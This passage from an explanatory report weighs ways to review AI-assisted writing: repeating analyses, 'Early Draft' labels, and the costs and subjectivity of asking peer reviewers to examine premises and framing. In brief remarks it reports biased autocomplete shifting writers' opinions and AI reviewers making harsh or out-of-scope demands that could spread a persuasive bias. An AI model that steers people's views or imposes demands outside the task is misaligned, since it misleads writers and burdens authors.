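The main drawback of repeating an analysis is that it can double the work. That is justified for a decision such as whether to close a bus service, but not for every memo. Organisations could repeat a random sample of their AI-assisted analyses to learn how often the conclusions change. The literature reviews show that such comparisons can work on AI-assisted text, but they covered only one subject, and nobody appears to have tested the method in a randomised trial.

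Labelling a document as a draft takes almost no effort, and it is the only one of these changes to human review with experimental evidence from AI-polished text. In Atlassian's experiment, an "Early Draft" label with a request for feedback undid almost all the harm from AI polish. One of the flaws, an unsuitable measure of success, was close to a bad premise. But the label only brought reviewers back to about the level of those who read the unpolished version, who also missed flaws.

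Warning people who wrote with biased autocomplete did not reduce its influence on their opinions. The early-draft label may have worked better because it went to reviewers rather than writers and invited criticism. Its effect could fade if it appeared on every document, and it wouldn't suit some work, such as a brief that a lawyer files in court.

### The case against a wider remit

Asking every reviewer to examine premises and framing would take much more time than checking flagged references. If each of the 19,525 submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference had three reviewers, and each spent an extra half-hour on these questions, that would add about 29,000 hours. People would need roughly 490 hours to check the references that software had flagged. Reviewers without an extra half-hour would have to spend less time on the rest of the review, and they already miss most of the methodological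 errors in seeded-error studies.

Training might help reviewers use their time better, but *The present and future of peer review* concludes that there is little evidence that it works, and that it would be hard to offer on a large scale. Recruiting more reviewers would also be hard, because editors already struggle to find them.

Objections to framing are more subjective than objections to a fake citation. In Kim and colleagues' study, two experts rated each of 908 criticisms. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on its significance. The researchers who studied spin in melanoma reviews called assessing it "inherently subjective", and they had several days of training to make their judgements more consistent. Few peer reviewers would get that much training.

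If reviewers could block work because they disliked its framing, the outcome would depend even more on who reviewed it, which already matters a lot. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Reviewers may also replace the author's slant with their own. In the 2016 study of spin, some journal reviewers asked authors to add spin. A reviewer who holds the standard view in a field may regard any challenge to it as a false premise. According to *The present and future of peer review*, asking reviewers to guess whether their colleagues will like a paper might make their ratings more consistent, but it could also discourage debate.

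AI reviewers could make this worse by applying the same standards everywhere. In the Nature-family study, scientists often complained that the AI reviewers' demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. If thousands of authors revise their papers to satisfy the same few models, the papers may become more alike, and a persuasive bias in those models could spread through reviews as well as drafts.

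Courts have another reason for caution, because a clerk who tried to remove the slant from each brief could weaken one side's argument before the judge heard it. A clerk who does independent research avoids this problem.

These objections apply most strongly to requiring every reviewer to check premises and framing and letting them reject work that fails. They are weaker when a reviewer has one specific question and a record that can help answer it, such as whether the published outcome matches the registered one. Authors could also be allowed to explain why they disagree and leave the text unchanged, as some did at PCORI. Reviewers would then have to give a reason for questioning a premise, but wouldn't have to prove it wrong first.
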